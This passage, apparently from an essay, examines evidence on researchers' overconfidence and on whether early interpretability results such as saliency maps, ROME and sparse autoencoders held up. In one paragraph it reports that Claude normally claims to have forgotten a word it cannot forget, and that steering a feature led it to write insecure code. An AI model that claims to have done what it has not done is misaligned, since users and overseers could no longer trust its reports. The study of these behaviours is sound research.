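Ioannidis also argues that isolated findings are less reliable in popular fields. If ten teams test the same idea and outsiders hear only that at least one succeeded, the share of true findings in the example drops from 80% to 38%, even without bias, because any of the ten could get a positive result by chance. Once a positive claim is well known, refuting it becomes attractive too, and he describes fields that swing rapidly between extreme claims and equally extreme rebuttals. A dramatic negative paper about a fashionable method therefore deserves some of the same suspicion as the paper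 that made it popular.

Nobody has measured R or u for interpretability, so the 47% is not an estimate for that field. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, call the argument partly circular, because the model severely limits how much evidence any study can provide. With u at 0.2, as in the example, only 56% of positive findings would be true even if the tests were free of error. Ioannidis, in his 2007 *Author's Reply*, presents this ceiling as a useful feature of the model. The ceiling is reasonable if bias stays the same however good the tests become, but a decisive test usually leaves less room for bias.

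The formula also treats every idea as either true or false, an assumption that *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* examines. But a feature's label can be partly right, as with the Arabic-script feature, which missed some Arabic prefixes.

### Checking only the bad news

Motivated reasoning, in which researchers judge welcome evidence too generously, can lead them to check results unevenly. Suppose bugs in a team's code are equally likely to make a new method look better or worse than it is. The researchers find and fix bugs when a result is disappointing, but write up a good result without looking for any. Each fix makes the results more accurate, but nearly all the remaining bugs make the method look better than it is. A critic who hoped the method would fail would instead leave in place the bugs that make it look worse.

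Career pressure can lead scientists to check their work less. For *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) ran an experiment inside a survey of scientists from several fields, randomly varying how much competition the scientists believed a project faced. Those who believed competition was intense reported working faster and doing fewer quality checks. Because the level of competition was random, differences between the scientists or their usual projects are unlikely to explain the effect.

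The experiment measured haste, not what the scientists believed about their findings, so it doesn't directly test motivated reasoning. But it suggests that competition removes some of the checks that would expose a biased judgement. For example, an interpretability team that fears a rival will publish first might skip the comparison with a randomized network. The team would presumably be most tempted to skip it when the features already looked convincing, which is when the comparison could most weaken the team's claims.

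### How weak methods spread

Methods can get worse even if no researcher responds to incentives, as long as people with weaker methods get more of the jobs. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) demonstrated this by simulating 100 laboratories that never cheat. Each laboratory tests ideas, one in ten of which is true, and can publish a new finding only if it is positive. The laboratories vary in how much effort they put into rigour, which prevents false positives but slows the work. Success depends mostly on publications. Occasionally an old laboratory closes and a new one opens, copying a successful laboratory's methods with small random changes.

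In the model, a laboratory initially confirms 80% of the true ideas it tests and 5% of the false ones, and it has about a 63% chance of beginning a study in each round. With minimal effort, it would begin a study every round and confirm 67% of the false ideas. The formulas imply that it would then publish almost nine times as many findings, but only about 12% of them would be true, down from 64%. New laboratories mostly copy the prolific ones, so effort declines across the population.

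Smaldino and McElreath then had their simulated laboratories replicate each other's work, and set the penalty for a failed replication at 100 times the reward for the original finding. Effort fell more slowly than it had without replication, but it still reached its minimum, even when half of all studies were replications. Some careless laboratories always escaped detection, and these published the most.

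Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its written description and found a coding error in the original. With the error corrected, the simulated laboratories do almost nothing but replications for a while, because careless replications are easy to publish, but their effort still collapses.

An interpretability researcher can label a feature quickly by reading the texts that activate it most. It takes much longer to switch the feature off, look for it in a second network and repeat the analysis on a randomized network. The quick method produces more papers, and a student who learns it from a productive mentor may later teach it to others.

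Nobody has shown that this is happening in interpretability, and the simulation differs from the field in important ways. Smaldino and McElreath assume that journals never publish negative findings about new ideas, but interpretability researchers have published prominent ones. Many of those researchers also work for companies, which may care less than universities do about the number of papers. The field is also young, so its methods have passed through few generations of students.

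In *The natural selection of good science*, Stewart and Plotkin (2020) show that decline is not inevitable even when laboratories compete to publish positive findings. In their version of the model, effort also helps a laboratory choose what to test. With minimal effort, only 1% of the ideas it picks are true, but this rises towards 25% as effort increases. A careful laboratory that cuts its effort a little picks more false ideas, but its tests still reject most of them, so it publishes less. The population of laboratories can settle at high or low effort, depending on where it starts. Giving every laboratory the better ideas regardless of effort does not help, because effort then brings no advantage in choosing them.

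Interpretability is more likely to settle at high effort if thinking hard leads researchers to better hypotheses. Good theory would help, but Sharkey and colleagues list the weak theoretical foundations of current methods for splitting networks into parts as an open problem. Stewart and Plotkin also represent effort as a single number, so in their model a laboratory that chooses its ideas carefully also tests them carefully, although real researchers can do one without the other.

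### When the same rewards favour accuracy

Ambitious researchers also have selfish reasons to be right. If colleagues will soon build on a result, a mistake will waste their time and hurt the researcher's reputation. Someone who plans to spend two years developing a method wants to know early if it doesn't work. A company that relies on a probe to catch misuse of its models will suffer if the probe misses it. Ioannidis accepts that strong interests sometimes lead to larger studies and higher standards.

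Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) show in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* that replication raises the share of positive findings that are true. In the example with u = 0.2, if a second team with the same bias independently tests each idea, 75% of the ideas that pass both tests are true, compared with 47% of those that pass one test.

That calculation holds only if the two teams make independent errors, and teams that share a misleading measure will make the same ones. Heap and colleagues found that automated label scores are often similar for trained and random networks. Researchers who relied on those scores could build on one another's successes for a long time without noticing the problem.

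Researchers don't always take more care with results they expect others to use. Hill and Stein studied the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules, because it has objective measures of how well scientists have worked out each structure. They estimated each structure's importance by predicting its citations from facts available before the project began. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted importance were 60% more likely to have teams racing to solve them than those at the 10th. Scientists also finished these structures more than two months faster, and the quality of the structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025) that this reverses the usual assumption that people take more care over important work.

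Important proteins could be harder to work out, which might explain some of the gap. To test this, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose mission was to fill gaps in the archive and who cared less about publishing first. Quality fell less with importance in these groups, which suggests that competition caused at least part of the gap. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by working out the same structures again. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion over the archive's history.

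In protein research, the need for reliable results led to corrections, but mostly after the first teams had published. People usually have to judge an early interpretability report before any such correction. How soon it comes depends on the kind of claim. If a team releases its model and code, outsiders can repeat a measurement within days, and the team knows this when it publishes. An interpretation of a feature may go uncorrected until someone tries to use the feature to predict or change what a model does. Nobody can test a forecast that models will be readable in ten years by building on it.

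## How far do researchers in other fields overrate their own work?

Some predictions that researchers make about their own work can be checked within a few years, such as whether a conference will accept a paper or whether a clinical trial will meet its target. In machine learning and medicine, several teams have collected such predictions in advance and compared them with what happened. Others have studied how published claims of success depended on who funded the work or what the researchers compared it with.

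### Authors at machine-learning conferences

NeurIPS is one of the main machine-learning conferences, and interpretability researchers submit papers to it. In June 2021, a few days after the submission deadline, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues asked authors how likely the conference was to accept each of their papers (*How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, 2022). They told respondents in the question that NeurIPS had accepted about 21% of submissions over the previous four years. The median answer was 70%, and NeurIPS accepted 25.8% of submissions that year.

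About half of the 9,907 forecasts were 75% or higher, and more than one in twenty was 100%. Respondents gave only 26.7% of the possible forecasts, but their papers were not unusually good, since 27% of the forecasts were for papers that NeurIPS later accepted.

Rastogi and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counting acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0. Lower scores are better. Answering 50% for every paper would score 0.25, and answering 25% would score about 0.19 if a quarter of the papers were accepted. Men averaged 0.40 and women 0.44. Authors whom the conference had invited to oversee other reviewers, presumably among the most experienced, averaged 0.33, which is still worse than answering 50% every time.

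The forecasts may not have been entirely sincere. The survey team promised to keep the answers from reviewers and co-authors, but acknowledges that anyone who feared a leak had a reason to sound confident.

Forecasts of up to 35% were close to the actual acceptance rates. Forecasts above 35% did not correlate with acceptance, and papers with a forecast of 90% were accepted about as often as papers with a forecast of 50%. Fewer than 15% of the forecasts were below 40%, so most were nearly useless for predicting which papers would be accepted.

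However, forecasts that are far too high can still be useful if they rank papers correctly. Suppose an author has three papers whose true chances are 20%, 30% and 40%, and forecasts 60%, 70% and 80%. Each forecast is 40 points too high, but the papers are in the right order. If another author with the same three papers forecasts 70% for each, the average error is also 40 points, but a reader can't tell which paper is best.

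Rastogi and colleagues also asked authors with several submissions to rank them by scientific contribution. When NeurIPS accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the accepted one higher 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Co-authors who ranked the same two papers agreed about as often, 68% of the time.

*The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied such rankings at another leading conference. Just after the deadline, 1,342 authors ranked their own submissions, 2,592 papers in total. ICML later accepted 37.8% of the papers at the top of an author's list and 26.1% of those at the bottom. The difference in review scores was small (4.80 against 4.50 on a ten-point scale) but far too consistent to be chance.

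Authors were fairly realistic about how weak this relationship would be. On average, they put the chance that their lowest-ranked paper would score at least as well as their favourite at 36.6%, and this happened to 42.2% of them. Their average estimate was therefore about 6 percentage points too low, whereas the average forecast at NeurIPS was about 42 points too high. People seem to be much more realistic when they compare their own papers with each other than when they compare them with other people's.

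Su and colleagues then tested whether the rankings could correct reviewers' scores. Suppose four papers score 8, 7, 4 and 3, but their author ranks the third above the second. The method changes the scores as little as possible to fit the author's order, so the second and third papers both get 5.5. They picked one review of each paper at random, corrected its score, and compared it with the average of the paper's other reviews. The corrected scores were closer to that average than the original ones. The authors evidently knew something about their papers, or at least about what reviewers would generally think of them, that a single reviewer missed.

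Rastogi's team had objected to an earlier version of this proposal because co-authors disagree too often for any one author's ranking to be a gold standard. The ICML results suggest that a ranking can be useful even if it isn't a gold standard. In *Rejoinder*, their May 2026 reply to published comments on the experiment, Su, Zhang and colleagues write that many commentators endorsed their statistical approach and suggested other signals to combine with the rankings.

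### Do authors know which papers will matter?

Reviewers can misjudge papers, so agreement with them is a limited test. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, followed 1,527 of the ICML submissions for 16 months and counted their citations. Papers that an author had ranked first received 20 citations on average, twice as many as those an author had ranked last. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had been ranked first by at least one author, and five had been ranked last by at least one.

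Su and colleagues conclude that authors' rankings of their own papers predict citations better than reviewers' scores do. This looks right for the rejected papers, where authors' favourites averaged 12.4 citations and their least favourites 6.4. When the team sorted the same papers by the reviewers' final scores, the averages were 10.0 and 9.2.

For accepted papers, the advantage of authors' rankings over reviewers' scores may depend on a single paper with 979 citations. Its authors ranked it first, while reviewers scored it below the authors' other submissions. The comparison covers 280 authors, so this paper adds about 3.5 citations to the average for the authors' favourites and the same to the average for the papers that reviewers liked least. Without it, the difference in average citations between preferred papers and the others would be about 10 when sorting by authors' rankings and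 about 11 when sorting by reviewers' scores. An extreme paper hardly affects the 75th percentile, where both methods give 21 citations for the preferred papers and 15 for the others.

Citations also measure attention more directly than quality, and an author who believes in a paper may promote it harder. The team adjusted for self-citations and early posting online, but those adjustments wouldn't account for extra talks or conversations. The rankings were still clearly informative, even though they came from the same sort of people whose absolute forecasts were so inflated at NeurIPS.

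### Clinical trials and promising discoveries

Medical researchers must say in advance what would count as success in a clinical trial, which makes their forecasts easier to check. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (Benjamin, Hey and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the scientists in charge of 4,443 newly registered trials, and 740 replied. They estimated the probability that the treatment would show a statistically significant benefit on the trial's main outcome, that the trial would recruit as many patients as planned, and that it would finish by its registered completion date.

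| Event | Trials with a known outcome | Average forecast | How often it happened | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.76 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.64 |
| Finished on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.55 |

The last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen successful trial had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing would give 0.5.

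The scientists overrated their treatments much less than their ability to run a trial. Forecasts of a significant benefit were about 16 points too high on average, while forecasts of finishing on time were about 59 points too high. The forecasts of benefit separated trials that succeeded from trials that failed reasonably well, but the stated probabilities had a Brier score of 0.25, no better than forecasting 50% for every trial.

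The survey has obvious weaknesses. Only 16.7% of the scientists replied, they weren't rewarded for accuracy, and some may have thought they ought to sound optimistic about their own trials. Benjamin and colleagues also suspect that good trial results were more likely to be reported, in which case the real overestimate was larger.

It is also unclear whether the scientists were too optimistic because the trials were their own. The paper mentions an earlier study of neurology trials, which did not find that researchers involved in a trial were more hopeful about the treatment than independent experts. If that is typical, much of the optimism is shared across the profession, and asking a colleague with no stake in the trial would do little to correct it.

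Laboratory scientists often suggest benefits much further off than the few years a trial forecast covers, such as a new treatment based on a finding in cells or animals. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003) traced 101 articles, published in six leading journals between 1979 and 1983, that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. By October 2002, 27 of the promised technologies had reached a randomized trial and 19 had succeeded in at least one. Five were licensed for clinical use, and only one of those was in extensive use.

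One success in 101 doesn't by itself show that the scientists overrated their work, because the articles did not give probabilities. A scientist who writes that a discovery could lead to a vaccine may privately put the chance at 5%, and a 5% chance of a vaccine can be well worth pursuing. There was also no comparison with similar articles that made no such promise, so we can't tell whether the articles that did were more likely to succeed. As a base rate, a medical use promised in a basic-science paper of that period had roughly a one in twenty chance of being in licensed use about twenty years later.

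Industry involvement was the strongest predictor that a discovery would reach human testing, and having an author from a company sped this up about eightfold. Companies may have picked the better discoveries, or they may simply have had the money to test them. People do not always pick the better candidates, and *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* describes a study of 1,026 potential stroke treatments that researchers had tried in animals. The treatments that went on to human testing had not protected the animals' brains any better than the rest.

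### When the maker pays for the trial

None of these surveys isolates the effect of money. Researchers most often study that effect by comparing drug trials that have industry funding with those that don't. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers making such comparisons in its 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

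Trials with industry sponsors were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the sponsor's product worked. If 50 out of every 100 independent trials favoured a product, about 64 out of 100 sponsored trials would. Sponsored trials were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, although Cochrane rates this evidence as low quality. Their conclusions agreed with their own results less often than those of other trials did, which suggests that some of the bias arises when researchers interpret the results.

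Readers could not have identified the sponsored trials by looking for poor methods. The review found no difference between sponsored and other trials in how they assigned patients to treatments or followed them up, and the sponsored trials were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment.

Cochrane concludes that sponsorship leads to more favourable results, but the comparison alone cannot establish this. A company might pay for trials only of drugs it has good reason to think will work, and its success rate would then be high without any bias. It might also test its drug against a weak competitor, and the result would be accurate but flattering.

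*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials with only industry funding, and in 85 of 106 with mixed funding. These more recent figures have the same problem, because successful trials presumably attract more citations, so less-cited trials probably succeed less often.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided much of this by comparing differently funded trials of the same antidepressants and antipsychotics. Wyeth, for instance, made the antidepressant Effexor and paid for 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials of the same two drugs that had other funding.

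Across all the drugs, a treatment looked 49% more effective when its maker was involved in the trial than when it faced the same competitors without its maker's involvement. It was also 43% more likely to show a statistically significant improvement. Because each comparison uses the same drugs, companies picking good drugs or weak competitors cannot explain these differences. Oostrom found that companies also do both, so simple comparisons of sponsored and independent trials mix several effects.

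Most of the 49% difference arose because trials that made the sponsor's drug look good were more likely to be published in a journal. The difference largely disappeared when Oostrom added unpublished trials to the data. Trial lengths, doses and kinds of patients were similar regardless of who paid. The effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. Other reforms happened at around the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

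Rivalry between drug companies also seems to distort results. The sponsorship effect was larger when Oostrom compared only trials paid for by drug companies. In those trials, a drug that wasn't funded by its own maker was often being compared with the funder's product, so the funder had a reason to want it to do badly. A competitor's negative finding may therefore deserve as much skepticism as the maker's positive one.

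### Weak baselines in machine learning

The drug studies concern an industry with large sums at stake and strict rules. Machine learning has fewer rules, and researchers usually choose what to compare a new method with. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, examined that choice in research that uses neural networks to solve the equations of fluid motion.

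Computers have solved such equations for decades with standard numerical methods. These give approximate answers, and a rougher answer takes less time. A neural network can also learn to produce approximate answers, and many papers report that it is much faster than the standard methods.

McGreivy and Hakim looked for two faults in these comparisons. Some papers timed the network against a standard method set to be far more accurate, which is unfair because the standard method could also have given a rougher answer in less time. Other papers used a standard method that was a poor choice for the equation.

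The reviewers found 82 papers that compared the speed of a neural network with that of a standard method, and 76 of these claimed the network was faster. Of the 76, 60 had at least one of the two faults, two were doubtful and 14 seemed fair, even though the reviewers passed a comparison whenever they were unsure. The fair comparisons tended to report smaller improvements.

McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with a better standard method, which beat the network in seven. The most-cited paper had reported that its network was up to 1,000 times faster, but in the repeat the network was 7 times faster. Another paper's network, reported as 12 times faster, was between 35 and 500 times slower. The ten papers were mostly well-known ones on simpler problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

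Even among the ten most-cited papers, nine had used a weak baseline. This is a reason for caution about the ICML citation study, because an author who correctly predicts which of several papers will be cited most has not necessarily predicted which one will hold up.

One popular way of solving these equations with a neural network is known to be slower than standard methods. In a random sample of 60 papers that used it, only 5 mentioned in the abstract how its speed compared, while 61 of the 76 papers that claimed to be faster gave the comparison there. Researchers who use the slower technique may consider speed unimportant for their purposes, which would explain part of the difference. But only 7 of the 60 papers gave the comparison anywhere, so a newcomer who read the literature would form a much more favorable view of the technique than the researchers themselves had.

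McGreivy and Hakim attribute the problem partly to ignorance, because machine-learning researchers often don't know which standard method is best for a given equation, and even specialists find this hard to predict. They also blame incentives, since conferences prefer positive results and careers in the area depend on the belief that machine learning will be useful to science. They think most of the researchers meant well but were more interested in finding out where machine learning helps than in reporting where it doesn't.

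The two reviewers are experts in the older methods and may have enjoyed defending them. But they explain their verdict on each paper, and anyone who doubts the ten repeated tests can rerun them.

### What carries over to interpretability

The conference surveys are the most direct evidence, because some of the respondents probably worked on interpretability. But they measure how well authors predict acceptance, and a conference can accept a false paper or reject a true one. The surveys show that authors badly misjudge how others will receive their work, so they probably overrate the work itself.

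It is harder to apply the finding about the value of authors' rankings to interpretability. At ICML the rankings were private and didn't affect decisions, and only 59.4% of authors said they would probably give the same ranking if it did. Interpretability researchers announce their results publicly, and investors and employers may act on those announcements. A researcher's private opinion about which of several results is strongest is therefore probably more informative than the order in which an employer promotes them.

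Clinical trials have an agreed main outcome and a date by which it should be known. Interpretability researchers rarely commit to either, which leaves them more room for optimism than the scientists running trials had and makes that optimism harder to measure. The 16-point overestimate for treatments therefore can't serve as an estimate for interpretability. The long record of promising medical discoveries is an even weaker guide, because a new drug has to be safe in humans and get through years of trials, while researchers can test a new way of reading a neural network on many models within weeks.

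Drug companies also have different incentives from most funders of AI safety. A drug company profits if doctors believe its drug works, at least until someone shows that it doesn't. A charity such as Coefficient Giving has no product to sell, and false reassurance about an AI model would defeat the purpose of its grants, although its staff may still like to be proved right about what they chose to fund. Goodfire is closer to a drug company because it sells interpretability to customers, and an AI company that used interpretability to argue that its own model was safe would be even closer.

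Sponsorship could bias results at any of these organisations in the same way it did in the drug trials. Most of that bias came from unpublished unfavourable trials, which Oostrom could measure only because regulators and registries had kept records of them. Interpretability experiments seldom leave a public record unless someone writes them up, so if teams aren't publishing their disappointing results, outsiders have no comparable way to count them.

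Weak baselines are the problem most likely to carry over to interpretability, since its researchers also work in machine learning and choose their own comparisons. When they use interpretability for an ordinary task, such as detecting harmful requests, anyone can test their method against a simpler one, as McGreivy and Hakim did for fluids. Explanations of what a network is doing are harder to check this way because they have no agreed measure like speed or accuracy.

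## Have early interpretability results held up?

Interpretability is too young to have a twenty-year record like the one for promising medical discoveries, but researchers have retested several of its best-known early results. In three older cases, the original observations were sound, but people had misinterpreted them.

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter to a network's decision. In a photograph of a bird, a typical map highlights the bird, which looks like a good explanation. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues tested these maps by replacing a trained network's settings with random numbers, layer by layer. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change substantially as that learning is erased. Maps from some popular methods barely changed, which showed that they mostly reflected outlines in the photograph. Other methods passed the test. Hendrycks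 and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, cite the test as a failure of saliency maps in general and leave out the methods that passed.

Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in the language model BERT. In one collection of text, a neuron's top sentences had an obvious theme. In another, the same neuron's top sentences were quite different and no longer had that theme. Any one collection covers only a narrow range of possible sentences, so a neuron that responds to something complicated can appear to respond to something simple.

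Researchers also thought they had found where a language model stores facts. A 2022 method called ROME located the layers that seemed to hold a fact, then edited the model there. After an edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model even gave directions to Rome when asked how to reach the tower. But Hase and colleagues (2023) found that a layer's apparent importance for a fact barely predicted how well editing that layer would work.

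In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind compared the model's knowledge to a database. The edit may add many new records that drown out the old one rather than replace it. If someone tells the edited model that they love the Eiffel Tower and then asks where Barack Obama was born, it may answer "Rome". Nanda still thinks the original work was good, and that the spread of the change to related questions showed something real about how models organise knowledge. But using such a method to delete dangerous knowledge might only hide it.

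### What Anthropic claimed for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) attracted more hope than any of these methods, and researchers have tested them more thoroughly. The first prominent claim came in October 2023, when Bricken and colleagues reported that an SAE could split the activity of a small, one-layer model into features that people could mostly understand.

That result held up. When the team trained a second model and a second SAE from a different random start, the typical feature had a close counterpart, with a median correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Nanda, whom Anthropic had invited to comment, trained his own SAE on a different one-layer model and wrote that the core results seemed to replicate. Oddly, more than half of his features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these were versions of a single feature that he could not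 interpret.

Bricken and colleagues hoped to monitor and steer models through their features, and were "quite hopeful" that SAEs or similar methods would work on the largest models. The same pages contain serious caveats. The team described itself as "wandering in the dark" because it had no systematic way to recognise a good feature. It calculated that an SAE with 100 features per neuron, for a single layer of 10,000 neurons, would need about 20 billion settings. Training it might cost more than training the original model. Even with a complete list of features, researchers would still have to combine millions of small findings into an account of the whole model.

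Some readers described the results more excitedly than the paper did. A month later, the Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* told a wide audience, half in jest, that Anthropic claimed to have looked inside an AI and seen its soul. One of the post's main examples was a feature that represented God. The blogger did explain the obstacles to scaling, including the cost of training an SAE for a model as large as GPT-4.

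In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was selling at the time. They trained three SAEs on activity halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. One feature responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE had learned only from text.

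Turning features up changed what Claude did. When the researchers set a feature for insecure code to five times its highest observed value, Claude wrote a program with a security flaw. In another test, they asked Claude to forget a word, which it cannot do but normally claims it has done. When they turned up a feature for internal conflict, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it.

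These experiments answered the objection that SAEs might work only on toy models, but they didn't establish how much of Claude the features covered. The SAEs reproduced at least 65% of the variation in the model's activity, but Korznikov and colleagues' tests on invented data showed that an SAE can score that well and still miss most of the true features. In the largest SAE, 65% of the features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million in use. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were still orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. Finding them all with current methods would take far more computing power than Anthropic had used to train Claude.

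The team also found it hard to measure whether a feature fires every time its concept appears, and it repeatedly warned against drawing conclusions about safety. A feature that responds to lies shows that the model represents lying, as any model trained on human writing would. Two months later, Chris Olah published a list of "The Next Five Hurdles" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Readers of Anthropic's technical writing could therefore see that its researchers thought a lot of work remained.

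### Casper's predictions

On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would contain. This was better than most criticism of early results, which comes after they have failed, when it is easy to say that the failure was predictable. A later page on the forecasting site Manifold, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, reproduces the predictions with his probabilities. He graded them in *EIS XIII* on the day the paper, which was on Claude 3 Sonnet, came out.

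| Casper's prediction (shortened) | Probability | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| People inspect features and judge whether they make sense | 99% | Yes |
| Turning hand-picked features up or down changes the output | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning through an SAE beats standard cheap fine-tuning | 20% | No |
| Running a model through its SAE removes abilities the SAE never saw | 20% | No |
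| Researchers find and fix a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data, competitively with other methods | 25% | No |
| Researchers find and fix a new fault that was not in that data | 5% | No |
| An SAE detects unusual events, such as attacks on the model | 15% | No |
| Training against disturbances to SAE features | 10% | No |
| Researchers make arbitrary edits, not ones chosen to suit the SAE | 5% | No |

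Casper gave the paper 1 − p points for each thing it did, where p was the probability he had assigned to its doing so, and −p points for each thing it did not do. The three things it did added 0.26 points and the seven it did not do subtracted 1.00, for a total of −0.74. His probabilities implied that the paper would do 3.74 of the ten things on average, and it did three. He concluded that the paper had underperformed his expectations.

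Casper's score is better evidence that he understood what Anthropic was likely to publish than that the paper was unexpectedly poor. If the ten predictions were independent, his own probabilities implied about a one-in-three chance that none of the last seven would happen, and the exact combination of outcomes was the most likely one.

The things that happened were demonstrations on hand-picked examples, while most of the things that did not happen would have required SAEs to compete with other methods or work on problems chosen in advance. Casper had expected this gap and considered it the main weakness of the research, though he also thought the paper was "full of brilliant experiments".

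Casper wrote the test and marked it himself, though Manifold's question-writer agreed with his marks. Anthropic had not promised any of the last seven items, and Casper said that some of them would not count as interpretability. He also told a commenter that the paper had not compared its SAE edits with any baseline, which was not quite right. Templeton and colleagues had built simple probes for a few cases, using the same handful of examples they used to find a feature. In most of these cases, the probes failed to steer the model even where the feature succeeded. The team added that it "remains to be seen" whether this was an advantage in practice. They did not test the established editing and fine-tuning methods that Casper had in mind.

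Other commenters defended Anthropic's priorities. One pointed out that independent researchers could run many of the missing experiments, but only a company with a large model could test whether SAEs would scale to it. They also saw some value in eye-catching results because they build excitement for the field.

The Manifold question was whether at least eight of Casper's ten items would happen within a year, on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. It resolved as "no" in June 2025. The person who ran it presumed that the answer was no and gave others a short time to object, so this was not a systematic search. Still, nobody seems to have made a convincing case that most of the practical uses had been achieved.

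Casper then asked whether "safety washing" (research that makes a company look responsible without making its products safer) might explain Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did. His evidence was that Anthropic and its staff promoted each paper heavily, did not submit their work to peer review, and seemed to have arranged for a New York Times article to appear with the new paper. This is good evidence that Anthropic wanted attention for its research, but a team that sincerely believed it was making AI safer would want attention too.

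### Who was to blame for a false claim to governments?

Casper also thought the way Anthropic presented its work seemed to have contributed to a false statement to policymakers. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI, told governments that safety advocates often describe AI models as black boxes, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue".

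Cody Rushing, a commenter who agreed with most of Casper's post, called this unfair. He wrote that Anthropic's team might have overstated how much its work helped safety, but had been clear that interpretability was far from solved. He quoted the team's admission in the new paper that SAEs might not be getting at "the fundamental thing we care about". He also quoted Olah, who had told the New York Times that many challenges remained but the one that had seemed scariest no longer looked like a roadblock.

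Nanda agreed with Rushing, but was blunter. He thought a16z was telling "bald faced lies to major governments" and had not been misled by Anthropic's hype. Nanda had once worked at Anthropic with Olah, but he now worked for a competitor, so he had no commercial reason to defend Anthropic.

Casper accepted that these points were "basically fair", but he thought that when governments come to believe interpretability is solved, people should ask where they got the idea. He suspected that statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" contributed to that belief. Someone else suggested that it was reasonable to ask researchers to write defensively, so that their words are harder to misuse, but admitted that this might take more effort than it is worth.

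The dates support Rushing and Nanda. Casper was writing on the day the Claude 3 Sonnet paper appeared, and a16z had already made its claim, so the sentence he quoted from that paper cannot have caused it. Until then, Anthropic's main SAE result concerned a one-layer model, and nobody could reasonably conclude from it that researchers had solved the black-box problem. The a16z statement also said that these advances ensured the integrity of open-source models, which suited a firm that opposed restrictions on them.

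Anthropic's optimism could still have made the claim easier to believe. In October 2023 the company said that the next main obstacle was engineering rather than science, and an investor who read only that might have been far too optimistic. On the available evidence, a16z was responsible for the false statement. Nobody has shown what a16z read, so we can only guess whether Anthropic contributed.

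### SAEs against simpler methods

Casper's complaint about missing comparisons soon led several teams to run them, which produced better evidence. Some of the most important results came from people who had hoped SAEs would do well.

One way to check the features found by SAEs is to compare them with features from a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues did this with a one-layer model and found that the trained model's features were clearly easier to describe. Heap and colleagues also saw a clear difference in small models, but it narrowed as the models grew, until trained and random models often had similar interpretability scores. The check that had reassured researchers about a toy model was therefore much weaker evidence about the larger models they wanted to understand. The trained models' features were still more abstract, so the result undermined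 the scores more than it undermined SAEs.

*AxBench* (2025) tested steering, the use that had made the Golden Gate Bridge feature famous. The task is to make a model work a given concept into its answer while still following the user's instruction and writing fluently. Another language model grades the answers. Asking for the concept in the prompt, the simplest alternative to an SAE, worked best. SAEs also did worse than several other methods that change a model's internal activity.

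Prompting is a strong alternative to internal steering when the goal is just to make a model talk about bridges. It is less helpful to someone who suspects that the model is ignoring its instructions, so internal steering can still be useful even though prompting outperformed it. But other internal methods would be just as useful in that situation, and they also outperformed SAEs.

The question is still open. The title of *Steering LLMs?* (2026) answers AxBench directly, claiming that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". The paper uses AxBench's own ratings to test steering on two layers of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, with topics from several Stack Exchange forums. A result on one model is not enough to reverse AxBench's finding, and "can" means only that SAEs win under some conditions. But the result is a reason not to treat AxBench's finding on steering as settled.

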